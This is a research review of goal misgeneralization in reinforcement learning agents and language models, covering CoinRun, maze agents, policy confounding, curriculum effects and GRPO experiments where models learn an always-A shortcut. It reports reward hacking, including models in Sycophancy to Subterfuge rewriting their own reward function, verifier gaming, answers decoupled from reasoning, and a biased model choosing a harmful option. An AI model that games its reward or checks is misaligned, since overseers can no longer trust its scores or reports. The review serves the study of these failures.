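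The bot is useful only because the agent can't see the order. The team points out that the agent could ignore the bot if it could observe everything that determines the reward and learn a separate value for every state. In these worlds the agent lacks that information, so the bot's route is its best evidence of where the next reward is.

The terrain, the obstacles, and the positions and order of the spheres varied during training. The researchers also used automatic domain randomization, an adaptive curriculum that adjusts the range of tasks to the agent's progress. The bot dropped out at random moments during an episode, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but an extra training signal taught its network to predict the bot's relative position, which drew the agent's attention to the bot.

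An agent that has only learned to stay close to the bot has nothing to do once the bot drops out, so the dropouts distinguish that goal from visiting the spheres in the right order. But an agent that copies the order the bot showed would still behave the same as one that uses the right order, because the training bot always knew the right order. Only a bot that made mistakes could have separated these two goals, so more variety in the terrain or obstacles would not have helped.

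Shah and colleagues tested the agent with the wrong-order bot in worlds 32 metres wide with five spheres, using 100 random seeds. Under the reward rules, an agent that follows this bot through ten spheres earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. To prevent this, the original team suggested training the agent with a wider range of bots so that it would learn to choose which ones to copy.

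This failure was unintended, so it is better evidence about ordinary training than an experiment designed to mislead an agent. But it doesn't show that adapting the tasks caused the failure, because the bot was reliable at every stage and the correlation would have been just as strong in a fixed distribution of tasks with the same bot.

### Episodes that end too soon

With short episodes, the agent starts over more often in the same number of steps and spends less time continuing after an early mistake has ruined the outcome. Short episodes also leave out whatever normally happens later.

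Shah and colleagues studied this in a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 in a collision unless it has a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. Monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them. The best policy focuses on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

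The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length and at least 3 billion steps per run. For each length, they set aside the best and worst runs and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so in short episodes an agent that always prefers shields to apples does about as well as one that prefers shields only while there are monsters. In the long test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and from then on the two preferences led to different behaviour. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed and ended up with fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. They shifted partly towards apples, so their behaviour was somewhere between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields.

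The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. Episodes of 100 steps were evidently long enough for the agents to practice without monsters.

Agents in this game earned points for apples and none for picking up shields. Even those trained on short episodes therefore had the information needed to tell the goals apart, but they could score well without using it.

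A trainer who gradually lengthened the episodes would begin with the distribution that produced the habit and end with one that did not. The experiment does not show what an agent would learn under this curriculum, because each agent trained on a single episode length.

### Correlations that come from the agent's own habits

The monsters disappeared because the agents destroyed them, so the agents' own behaviour determined which situations they met. This can happen in any environment, even if the trainer never changes the levels. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding. An agent that follows a particular policy creates correlations that would not hold if it behaved differently in the same environment.

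The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent can remember it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step.

An efficient agent moves up straight away after a green signal and down after a purple one. Once it always does so, being on the upper path means that the signal was green. The agent can then forget the signal and choose its goal by location alone. Suau and colleagues express the problem with the do-operator, a notation from the study of causes. It marks the difference between observing that something is the case and making it the case:

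Reward, given that the agent is at the green goal = +1

Reward, given do(the agent is at the green goal) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

The first line holds for the trained policy, which goes to the green goal only after a green signal. The second line covers every way of reaching that goal. A summary of the state that leaves out the signal is confounded by the policy, because it predicts the reward correctly only as long as the agent keeps to its usual routes.

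To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents on the original maze with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and tested them with ice in the middle of the maze. The ice pushed agents from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. Every resulting route had been possible in the original maze, but the agents could no longer choose the correct goal reliably. Their returns on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they kept practicing the original maze after mastering it and settled into a fixed route.

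Keeping older experience in the training data prevented this. DQN learns the value of actions from a store of past experience. It kept performing well on the icy maze with a store of 100,000 steps but got worse with one of 10,000, which soon contained only recent routes. With the small store, taking a random action 10% of the time solved the problem. PPO also kept performing well when a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time.

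In a second environment, adding random actions during training did not fix the problem. The agent collects a key near the beginning of a corridor and opens a door at the end, and it cannot directly observe whether it has the key. Every training run started at the first square, so the agent always had the key by the time it approached the door. It failed when the test started it near the door without the key. Starting some training runs that way would directly break the correlation between being near the door and having the key. A reverse curriculum would do this only if its random runs led back to states without the key.

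As with the corner-seeking mouse, we could say the agent has a wrong goal (reaching the door) or a wrong belief (that being near the door means it has the key). Either way, the agent no longer takes into account whether it has the key.

These experiments used small grids and fixed training environments. Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic settings, although *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies from 2018 to 2024 that report it. In some of these, agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their recent actions to tell how far they had got in an episode. We can infer that a curriculum might strengthen such habits if it keeps the agent on each stage until its behaviour is almost perfect and then discards the old levels. Varying where the agent starts might weaken them.

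### A corridor with the goal usually on the right

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can see which end has the goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for reaching the other end, and the episode stops in either case. The curriculum has 9,000 levels with the goal at the right end, followed by 1,000 with the goal at a random end, so the goal is on the left in about 500 levels.

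| Policy | Early levels | Final levels | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always go right | 100% | 50% | 95% |

The 95% figure comes from (9,000 + 500) / 10,000. All of the difference between the policies comes from the 500 levels with the goal on the left.

If training stops after the early levels, both policies have a perfect score, and the trainer has no way to tell them apart. If it stops n levels into the final stage, "always go right" has earned on average

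(9,000 + n/2) / (9,000 + n)

of the possible reward. For n = 100, this is 99.5%, although the policy has failed on half of the last 100 levels.

A running average can hide the problem in the same way. Suppose the trainer promotes the agent to longer corridors once its average since the beginning of training is at least 90%. An agent that always goes right would pass this test at any point in the run, because its average would fall to 90% only after 2,250 levels of the final stage.

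An average over the last 100 levels falls much faster, to about 90% after 20 levels of the final stage and to 50% after 100, so the agent would pass only if it were checked within about the first 20 levels. A separate score for levels with the goal on the left would reveal the problem at once, because the agent scores 0 on them. But to set up that score, the trainer must already suspect that direction matters.

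The learning algorithm is in a different position from the trainer. If it updates the policy only from recent levels, "always go right" is worth 50% in the final stage, whatever the overall average says, so there is strong pressure to change. Mixing in old levels weakens that pressure. If a third of the practice in the final stage came from early levels, the same proportion of old starting states as in Florensa and colleagues' method, "always go right" would earn

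1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%

and if the algorithm drew evenly from the whole run, the figure would be back at 95%. Old levels protect against forgetting, but here they also protect the proxy goal.

Choosing levels by success rate could make this problem worse. An agent that always goes right succeeds every time when the goal is on the right and fails every time when it is on the left, so a rule that keeps only levels with success rates between 10% and 90% would discard both kinds of level.

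## How a correlated feature becomes the goal an agent pursues

In the early levels of the corridor, an agent earns a perfect score whether it goes to the goal or always goes right, so something other than the reward has to determine which of the two it learns.

### Why the reward cannot decide

A policy gradient update uses what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. If two goals require the same actions on every training level, agents pursuing either goal generate the same data, and training longer on those levels only produces more of it.

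*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this situation. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the true goal and one that leads to very bad results outside training, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This result follows almost directly from the definitions and gives no probability for that outcome. Real learning algorithms favor some agents over others with the same score, so the agent that training produces depends on these biases.

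Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent can misgeneralize its goal only if two conditions hold. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to act capably on new ones, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy goal for it to learn. Many realistic tasks meet both conditions, but agents don't always learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect them to learn it when it is easier to learn than the true goal, because it relies on features that are simpler or that the network is biased towards, or because it is denser. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

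It may seem odd that density matters, since the agent never receives any reward for the proxy. A toy model shows how it can. Suppose an agent can only move left or right, and

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b·c))

where c is 1 if the agent sees a coin on its right, −1 if it sees one on its left, and 0 if it sees none. The weight a is a general tendency to go right, and b is a tendency to go towards coins. Both start at 0. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end and comes into view for the last 10% of the steps, and going right is equally valuable at every step.

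Every training step increases a, the agent's tendency to go right, but only steps with the coin in view increase b, its tendency to approach coins, so on average b never exceeds a tenth of a. By the time a reaches 4, the agent goes right at least 98% of the time and further updates are tiny. If we then put a coin on its left, a + b·c is still at least 3.6, and the agent goes right 97% of the time. It has learned to approach coins slightly, but its tendency to go right grew faster and left little error for training to correct.

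### Four games with a correct reward

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Each agent received only the game image as input and trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the trained agent did |
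|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line in random places | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

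In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to the coin, worth 10 points. On the test levels, it still avoided the enemies and obstacles competently. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often the agent reached an invisible coin. It reached the visible coin somewhat more often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on it.

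The agent was trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not learn location as a proxy. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward was consistent with either "yellow" or "line" as the goal, so choosing the gem counts as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

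Keys and Chests differs from the other games because the correlation in training was strong but incomplete. Collecting keys and opening chests have different optimal policies even on the training levels, so the formal definition of ambiguity doesn't cover this case. But keys were scarce enough in training that an agent could do well by valuing them for their own sake. On a test level with eight keys and four chests, four of the keys are useless and fetching them only delays the reward, but the agent fetched them anyway. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

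All four experiments used fixed training distributions, so they don't show what would happen to these agents in a later curriculum stage.

### Different proxies in the policy and the value estimate

PPO trains the policy, or actor, alongside a critic that estimates the expected return. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate. In these experiments, the actor and critic shared the same image-processing layers.

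To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different points in CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any point. The end-of-level images are the most informative because no reward is left there if the coin is missing, so a critic that tracked the coin would have given a much lower estimate for the images without one.

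The policy might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, or simply to go right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right through it every time. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. So the policy had learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be next to the wall".

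The policy and the critic could differ beyond the wall because no training level had anything there, so training had never corrected either of them. The critic's estimate may have fallen partly because the images were unfamiliar, which makes this test stronger evidence about the policy than about the critic. Still, it shows that we can't reliably infer what a policy pursues from its critic. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misgeneralize its goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

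### Whether the agent represents the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. They tested whether an agent could avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever that agent asked for help, the expert chose its action.

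At first, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was unsure. It rarely asked when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level, and it asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes there that the coin is missing. But training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it may never have learned what to do there. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure.

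The researchers then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did very well, but they used different strategies:

- The controller that saw the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent.
- The controller that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

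The second controller did not use the first one's strategy, which suggests that the agent's features did not clearly mark the coin. This evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked so well that detecting the coin would have helped the controller little, even if the features contained it. Training a classifier to detect the coin from those features would be a more direct test. The comparison with the invisible coin also suggests that the agent in the original experiment may have responded slightly to the coin.

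If the features leave out the coin, the network would have to learn to recognize the coin in a later curriculum stage before learning to pursue it.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a problem with the line-and-gem experiment, which seems to show that networks favour colour over shape. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, and this made lines disappear completely about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. In many of the original tests, the agent therefore couldn't have seen the red line.

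Researchers built a simpler version of the maze environment, with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first 100 still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

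One proposed explanation depends on how images are stored. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green should go to a green line, and one that relies on red should go to the gem. The apparent preference for shape would then be an arbitrary choice of colour channel. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents' choices between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

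The explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the line was visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly between pursuing a yellow line and pursuing a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape tended to matter more than colour to agents trained on a single object, so we can't say that networks generally favour colour. The preference can depend on details such as the objects, the backgrounds and the seed, so a test of one agent may give a different result from a test of another trained in the same way.

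### Inside a maze agent

The maze agent's network clearly represents the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks from the 2022 study. This network had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 25 squares at the top right, so it had to do more than go to one fixed corner.

They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside this region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they accounted for path length, so the mouse responded to how close the cheese looked. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which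 one it pursues.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers computed from the image. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used this information, the researchers ran it in 200 mazes and overwrote these channels with values from other mazes. At the point where the routes separated, this changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

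Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this layer often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

The researchers could also change the two tendencies separately. They calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that difference, which made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They did a similar calculation for the corner. Adding the resulting pattern made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to.

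A network can therefore learn a proxy goal alongside the intended one. The training levels may explain the contrast with CoinRun, because this mouse had to find the cheese within a region, while the CoinRun agent could earn every point without seeing the coin. If so, a mouse trained with the cheese in exactly one corner might not represent the cheese as well.

### Whether "goal" is too strong a word

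One could object that these agents have learned only habits, since "move right" in CoinRun is close to a habit of pressing one button and jumping over whatever is in the way.

The agents-and-devices definition compares how well a goal and a rule without a goal explain an agent's path. Suppose a mouse takes the only direct route, which is 20 steps long, to one of 400 squares. If it picked a square at random and went straight there, the probability of this path would be 1/400. If it chose one of four directions at random at every step, the probability would be 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The goal is a much better explanation, and its advantage grows with the length of the route.

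The calculation can also indicate which goal the agent has. Given a path τ, the probability of each reward function R is proportional to

p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is its prior weight. In their gridworld check, Langosco and colleagues gave equal weight to the goal of reaching each accessible square and to the intended goal, and allowed for random errors along the way. The devices were rules that chose an action from what was directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers wrote scripts to generate the paths, including one type that went to the goal's old location and another that wandered at random until it came across a familiar route. The check therefore shows that the formula can separate these cases, but it doesn't show that a trained network belongs to either. They also concede that the division into agents and devices is restrictive and doesn't naturally fit systems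 of several agents.

Orseau and colleagues developed this method in 2018. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that it rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Roughly, this view holds that whether a system is a goal-directed agent is not a fact independent of the observer, and that we can only ask how well the description fits the system's behaviour.

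Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. If a mouse goes to some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If a maze has no cheese, every policy is equally good at obtaining it, so even wandering at random is optimal for a cheese-seeker. They argue that looking inside the network doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to specify which goals to look for.

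A test can only compare the goals that somebody thought to include. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing the coin, and a test with a permeable wall showed that it wasn't pursuing the wall either. The goal "move right" fits both results, but so might other goals that nobody has tested. Still, we can observe whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner without settling what a goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is optimizing from how far we can describe it as optimizing any goal. The experiments with moved objects mostly address the first question.

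The word "goal" is easier to justify in the maze than in CoinRun. Each maze has only one route between any two squares, so a mouse that simply went up and right would often get stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze, it has to find a route. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks whether agents can pursue the proxy goal by scoring them as if it had been the reward. Its agents could do so on levels where they did badly on the true goal. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation* also had fairly consistent preferences. For about 90% of the object pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

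Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that behaviour alone can mislead us about an agent's goal, partly because an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They also describe a borderline case, in which GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its destination. It succeeded in every run. When they removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs. The key clearly attracted the model, as the extra keys attracted the agent in Keys and Chests, but so weakly that treating the key as its goal would make our predictions of its behaviour worse.

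## Language models trained on correct answers that follow a pattern

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Each question serves as a level, and the reward is correct as long as the checker is. Even then, a pattern in the questions can predict which answers are rewarded. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) uses the simplest such pattern, in which the right answer to every multiple-choice question is option A.

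### The always-A experiment

The researchers started with GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and had a language model write three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes. This gave them 1,266 training questions and a separate test set of 135. In the biased training set, the right answer is always at A. The control, an unbiased training set, has the same questions and options, but the right answer is shuffled among A, B, C and D, as it is in the test set.

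They trained ten models: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) and two Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion). The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Training had three stages:

1. The model gives only a letter.
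2. The model gives a letter and then its reasoning.
3. The model gives its reasoning and then a letter.

The reward depended on the format and the answer letter, not on the quality of the reasoning or whether the reasoning agreed with the letter. The stages changed only the format, and A was always the correct answer, so what Mishra and colleagues call a "biased curriculum" is in effect a fixed training distribution.

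On the shuffled test, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of questions correctly after unbiased training. After biased training, it answered about 26% correctly and chose A about 99% of the time. Biased training had little effect on the larger Qwen models, which kept high accuracy. The susceptible models shifted towards A during the biased training, so an existing preference for the first option does not explain the result.

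Choosing A scores badly on the shuffled questions, so by Langosco and colleagues' test it is goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. The paper's title uses the term "reward hacking" instead.

### Why a weak solver earns more by choosing A

A model that solves 67% of the biased questions earns more reward by taking the shortcut of choosing A than by working out the answers. A perfect solver would earn the same reward either way.

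Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of training that makes this more precise. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and training changes only the weights. If the weights come from a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities, gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ gives

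rate of change of log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − wⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

With only two policies, "choose A" and "solve", this simplifies to

2 · w(A) · w(solve) · (r(A) − r(solve))

The shift towards A is proportional to the difference in reward, which is 0.33 for a model that solves 67% of the questions and 0.05 for one that solves 95%. From the same starting weights, the shift therefore begins between six and seven times more slowly for the better solver. This could help to explain why the larger Qwen models resisted, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1-8B was a fairly good solver and still collapsed, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

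If two policies earn the same top reward, the first equation becomes (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄), where r* is that reward. As long as some other policy in the mixture earns less, the policy that starts with more weight increases its lead. Training can therefore amplify an initial preference for the shortcut even when the shortcut earns no more reward than the other policy.

GRPO also has no way to reward a worked answer more than a guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, spell out how it weights the responses when the reward is simply right or wrong. If n⁺ responses in a group are right and n⁻ are wrong, the weights are

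right: √(n⁻ / n⁺)    wrong: −√(n⁺ / n⁻)

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a biased question. Two reach A by working out the answer, two choose A without working it out, and four choose other letters. The right responses each get a weight of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The calculations that lead to a right answer differ from question to question, but every right response in the biased set contains the letter A. Training therefore makes the letter more likely on every question with mixed results, just as it strengthens the tendency to go right in the toy model of CoinRun. Once all eight responses choose A, their scores no longer differ, and the correctness reward stops reinforcing working out the answer.

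Wang and colleagues propose a variant that gives every right answer the same weight, so lucky guesses don't get especially large weights. This variant would not remove the always-A shortcut, because a correct guess would still get the same weight as a correct answer the model had worked out.

The order of the formats may also have made the model more likely to learn the shortcut. In the first stage, the model had no room to work anything out, so it was probably least reliable at solving the problems and gained the most from choosing A instead. Training some models in the final format from the start would test this.

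### Correct working followed by the wrong letter

Some of the models could still do the maths. In one test question, juice box A costs 4 dollars, box B costs 5 dollars more than A, and box C costs 7 dollars more than A. The task is to find how much more C costs than B. The biased Qwen2.5-3B calculated 9 dollars for B, 11 for C and a difference of 2, which was option D. It then chose option A, which was 3.

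Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. To measure it, they compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and separately had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table shows the share of test questions where the model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong letter, averaged over training runs. "Recovered" models were trained for 200 more steps on unbiased questions.

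| Model and check | Unbiased | Biased | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, number | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, judge | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, number | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, judge | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, number | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, judge | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

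A model that always chose A would be wrong on about three-quarters of the shuffled questions, so its decoupling rate could be at most about 75%. The judge's figure for Qwen2.5-3B is close to that limit, but the number check flagged less than a third as many cases, so the true frequency is uncertain. The judge also flagged decoupling in 31% of Gemma3-1B's answers after unbiased training and 27% after biased training, so its figures for weak models mean little without the control. Both checks show that biased training greatly increased decoupling in the first three models in the table.

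The reasoning shows that in many cases these models could still do maths, although their accuracy alone would suggest otherwise. Their choice of letter no longer depended on that ability. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found a related effect without any training. When every example in a prompt had A as its answer, models tended to produce reasoning that supported A. In the juice-box case, by contrast, the reasoning pointed to D, but the model chose a different letter.

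### Other subjects and a swapped pair of options

The researchers tested whether the habit extended beyond maths with 50 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, taking ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. None of the training questions came from MMLU. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of the 50 questions after biased training and 24–32% after unbiased training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share of A answers rose from 34% to 82%.

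They also gave the models one question about choosing a career, in which A was earning money by killing people and B was earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples after biased training, compared with 4% both before training and after unbiased training. The increase reflected a preference for the option's position rather than a change in values. When the researchers swapped the two options without changing their wording, the biased model chose killing in none of 50 samples.

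The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, which chose killing in 26% of samples, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. The result shows that a habit learned on harmless maths questions can produce a harmful answer in an unrelated context, though a single question is weak evidence about values in general.

### Uneven recovery

The 200 steps of unbiased training used the same reward and the final format, so choosing A now failed on most questions. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped separating its answers from its reasoning, while Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only partly and its results varied widely between runs.

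Recovery on maths did not always carry over to other subjects. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, which is no lower than the biased models' rate. Two runs of Llama 3.2-3B remained at 76% and 72%. On the career question, the recovered Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. This may be a small decline from the rate before recovery, but the 95% intervals overlap (71–92% before and 56–81% after). A developer who tested only maths could conclude that a model had recovered when it still favoured A in other subjects.

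In the main maths result, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell by 51 percentage points, which is too much to be explained by sampling error. With 135 questions, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.31 is about 4 points. The results on MMLU and recovery are less certain because they come from 50 questions and at most three training runs per model. Mishra and colleagues trained small adapters, which are weights added to a network while its original weights stay fixed. Training the whole network might produce a different pattern of collapse and recovery.

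The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers deliberately made the correlation perfect and easy to find, so we can learn little from it about how often such patterns occur by accident or how strong they must be for a model to learn them. Such patterns could also be hard to notice. Every training answer in the experiment is correct, so checking the answers one by one would not reveal the fault, which is visible only in the distribution of answers across the whole set.

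### A label that triggers needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths questions, for which Python is useful. In each main run, they added an irrelevant label to all the factual questions. They then tested the model on maths questions with and without the label.

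After training with a label that looked like a web index reference, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the label and 0.9% without it. On harder maths problems from the same collection as the training questions, it searched on 22.6% with the label and 2.7% without it. The reward depended only on the final answer, and a needless search often does no harm, so accuracy would not reliably show that the model had learned to search in response to the label.

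Attaching labels that suggested programming to the maths questions did not produce a comparable increase in needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, since the shortcut formed only for the tool the model had learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45–50% on maths. However, the experiment compared only one learned task with one unlearned task, so other differences between them could explain the result. The meaning of the label also mattered. Programming labels on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though they predicted the need for search perfectly.

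This seems to conflict with the always-A experiment, in which the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. A possible explanation is that a model picks up a pattern while the reward is still changing its behaviour. The reward has little effect on a model that already solves nearly every question, or on one that makes no progress. The two experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

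Yang and colleagues removed the habit by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. The effect of the label on searching fell to almost zero, and overall accuracy did not fall.

### When the reward itself is wrong

In the always-A experiment, the questions create the problem, although the reward is sound. The opposite case is a reward that accepts bad answers to ordinary questions. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) distinguishes training on inputs that contain a hint, with a normal checker, from training on normal inputs, with a checker that favours some irrelevant feature.

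In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a curriculum of environments whose rewards were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in an environment where they had never been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining the models not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies.

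Uuk and colleagues rate this as weak evidence for reward hacking, because the training was artificial and might have no natural counterpart. It is also poor evidence about curricula. The models earned rewards for gaming at every stage, so we can't tell how much the order of the environments contributed. A comparison with the same environments in random order would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of those rewards. Rewriting the reward function is also specification gaming, unlike the always-A habit.

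Later work isolates the effect of the reward more clearly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to find a general rule. A weak checker also accepted answers that merely listed the individual cases, while a stricter one did not. When a model was trained against the weak checker, a gap between its scores on the two checkers appeared midway through training and kept growing. When a model was trained against the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The always-A experiment did the reverse, keeping the reward the same and changing only the positions of the answers. A developer would fix the problem with the weak checker by improving the checker, and the always-A problem by shuffling the options.

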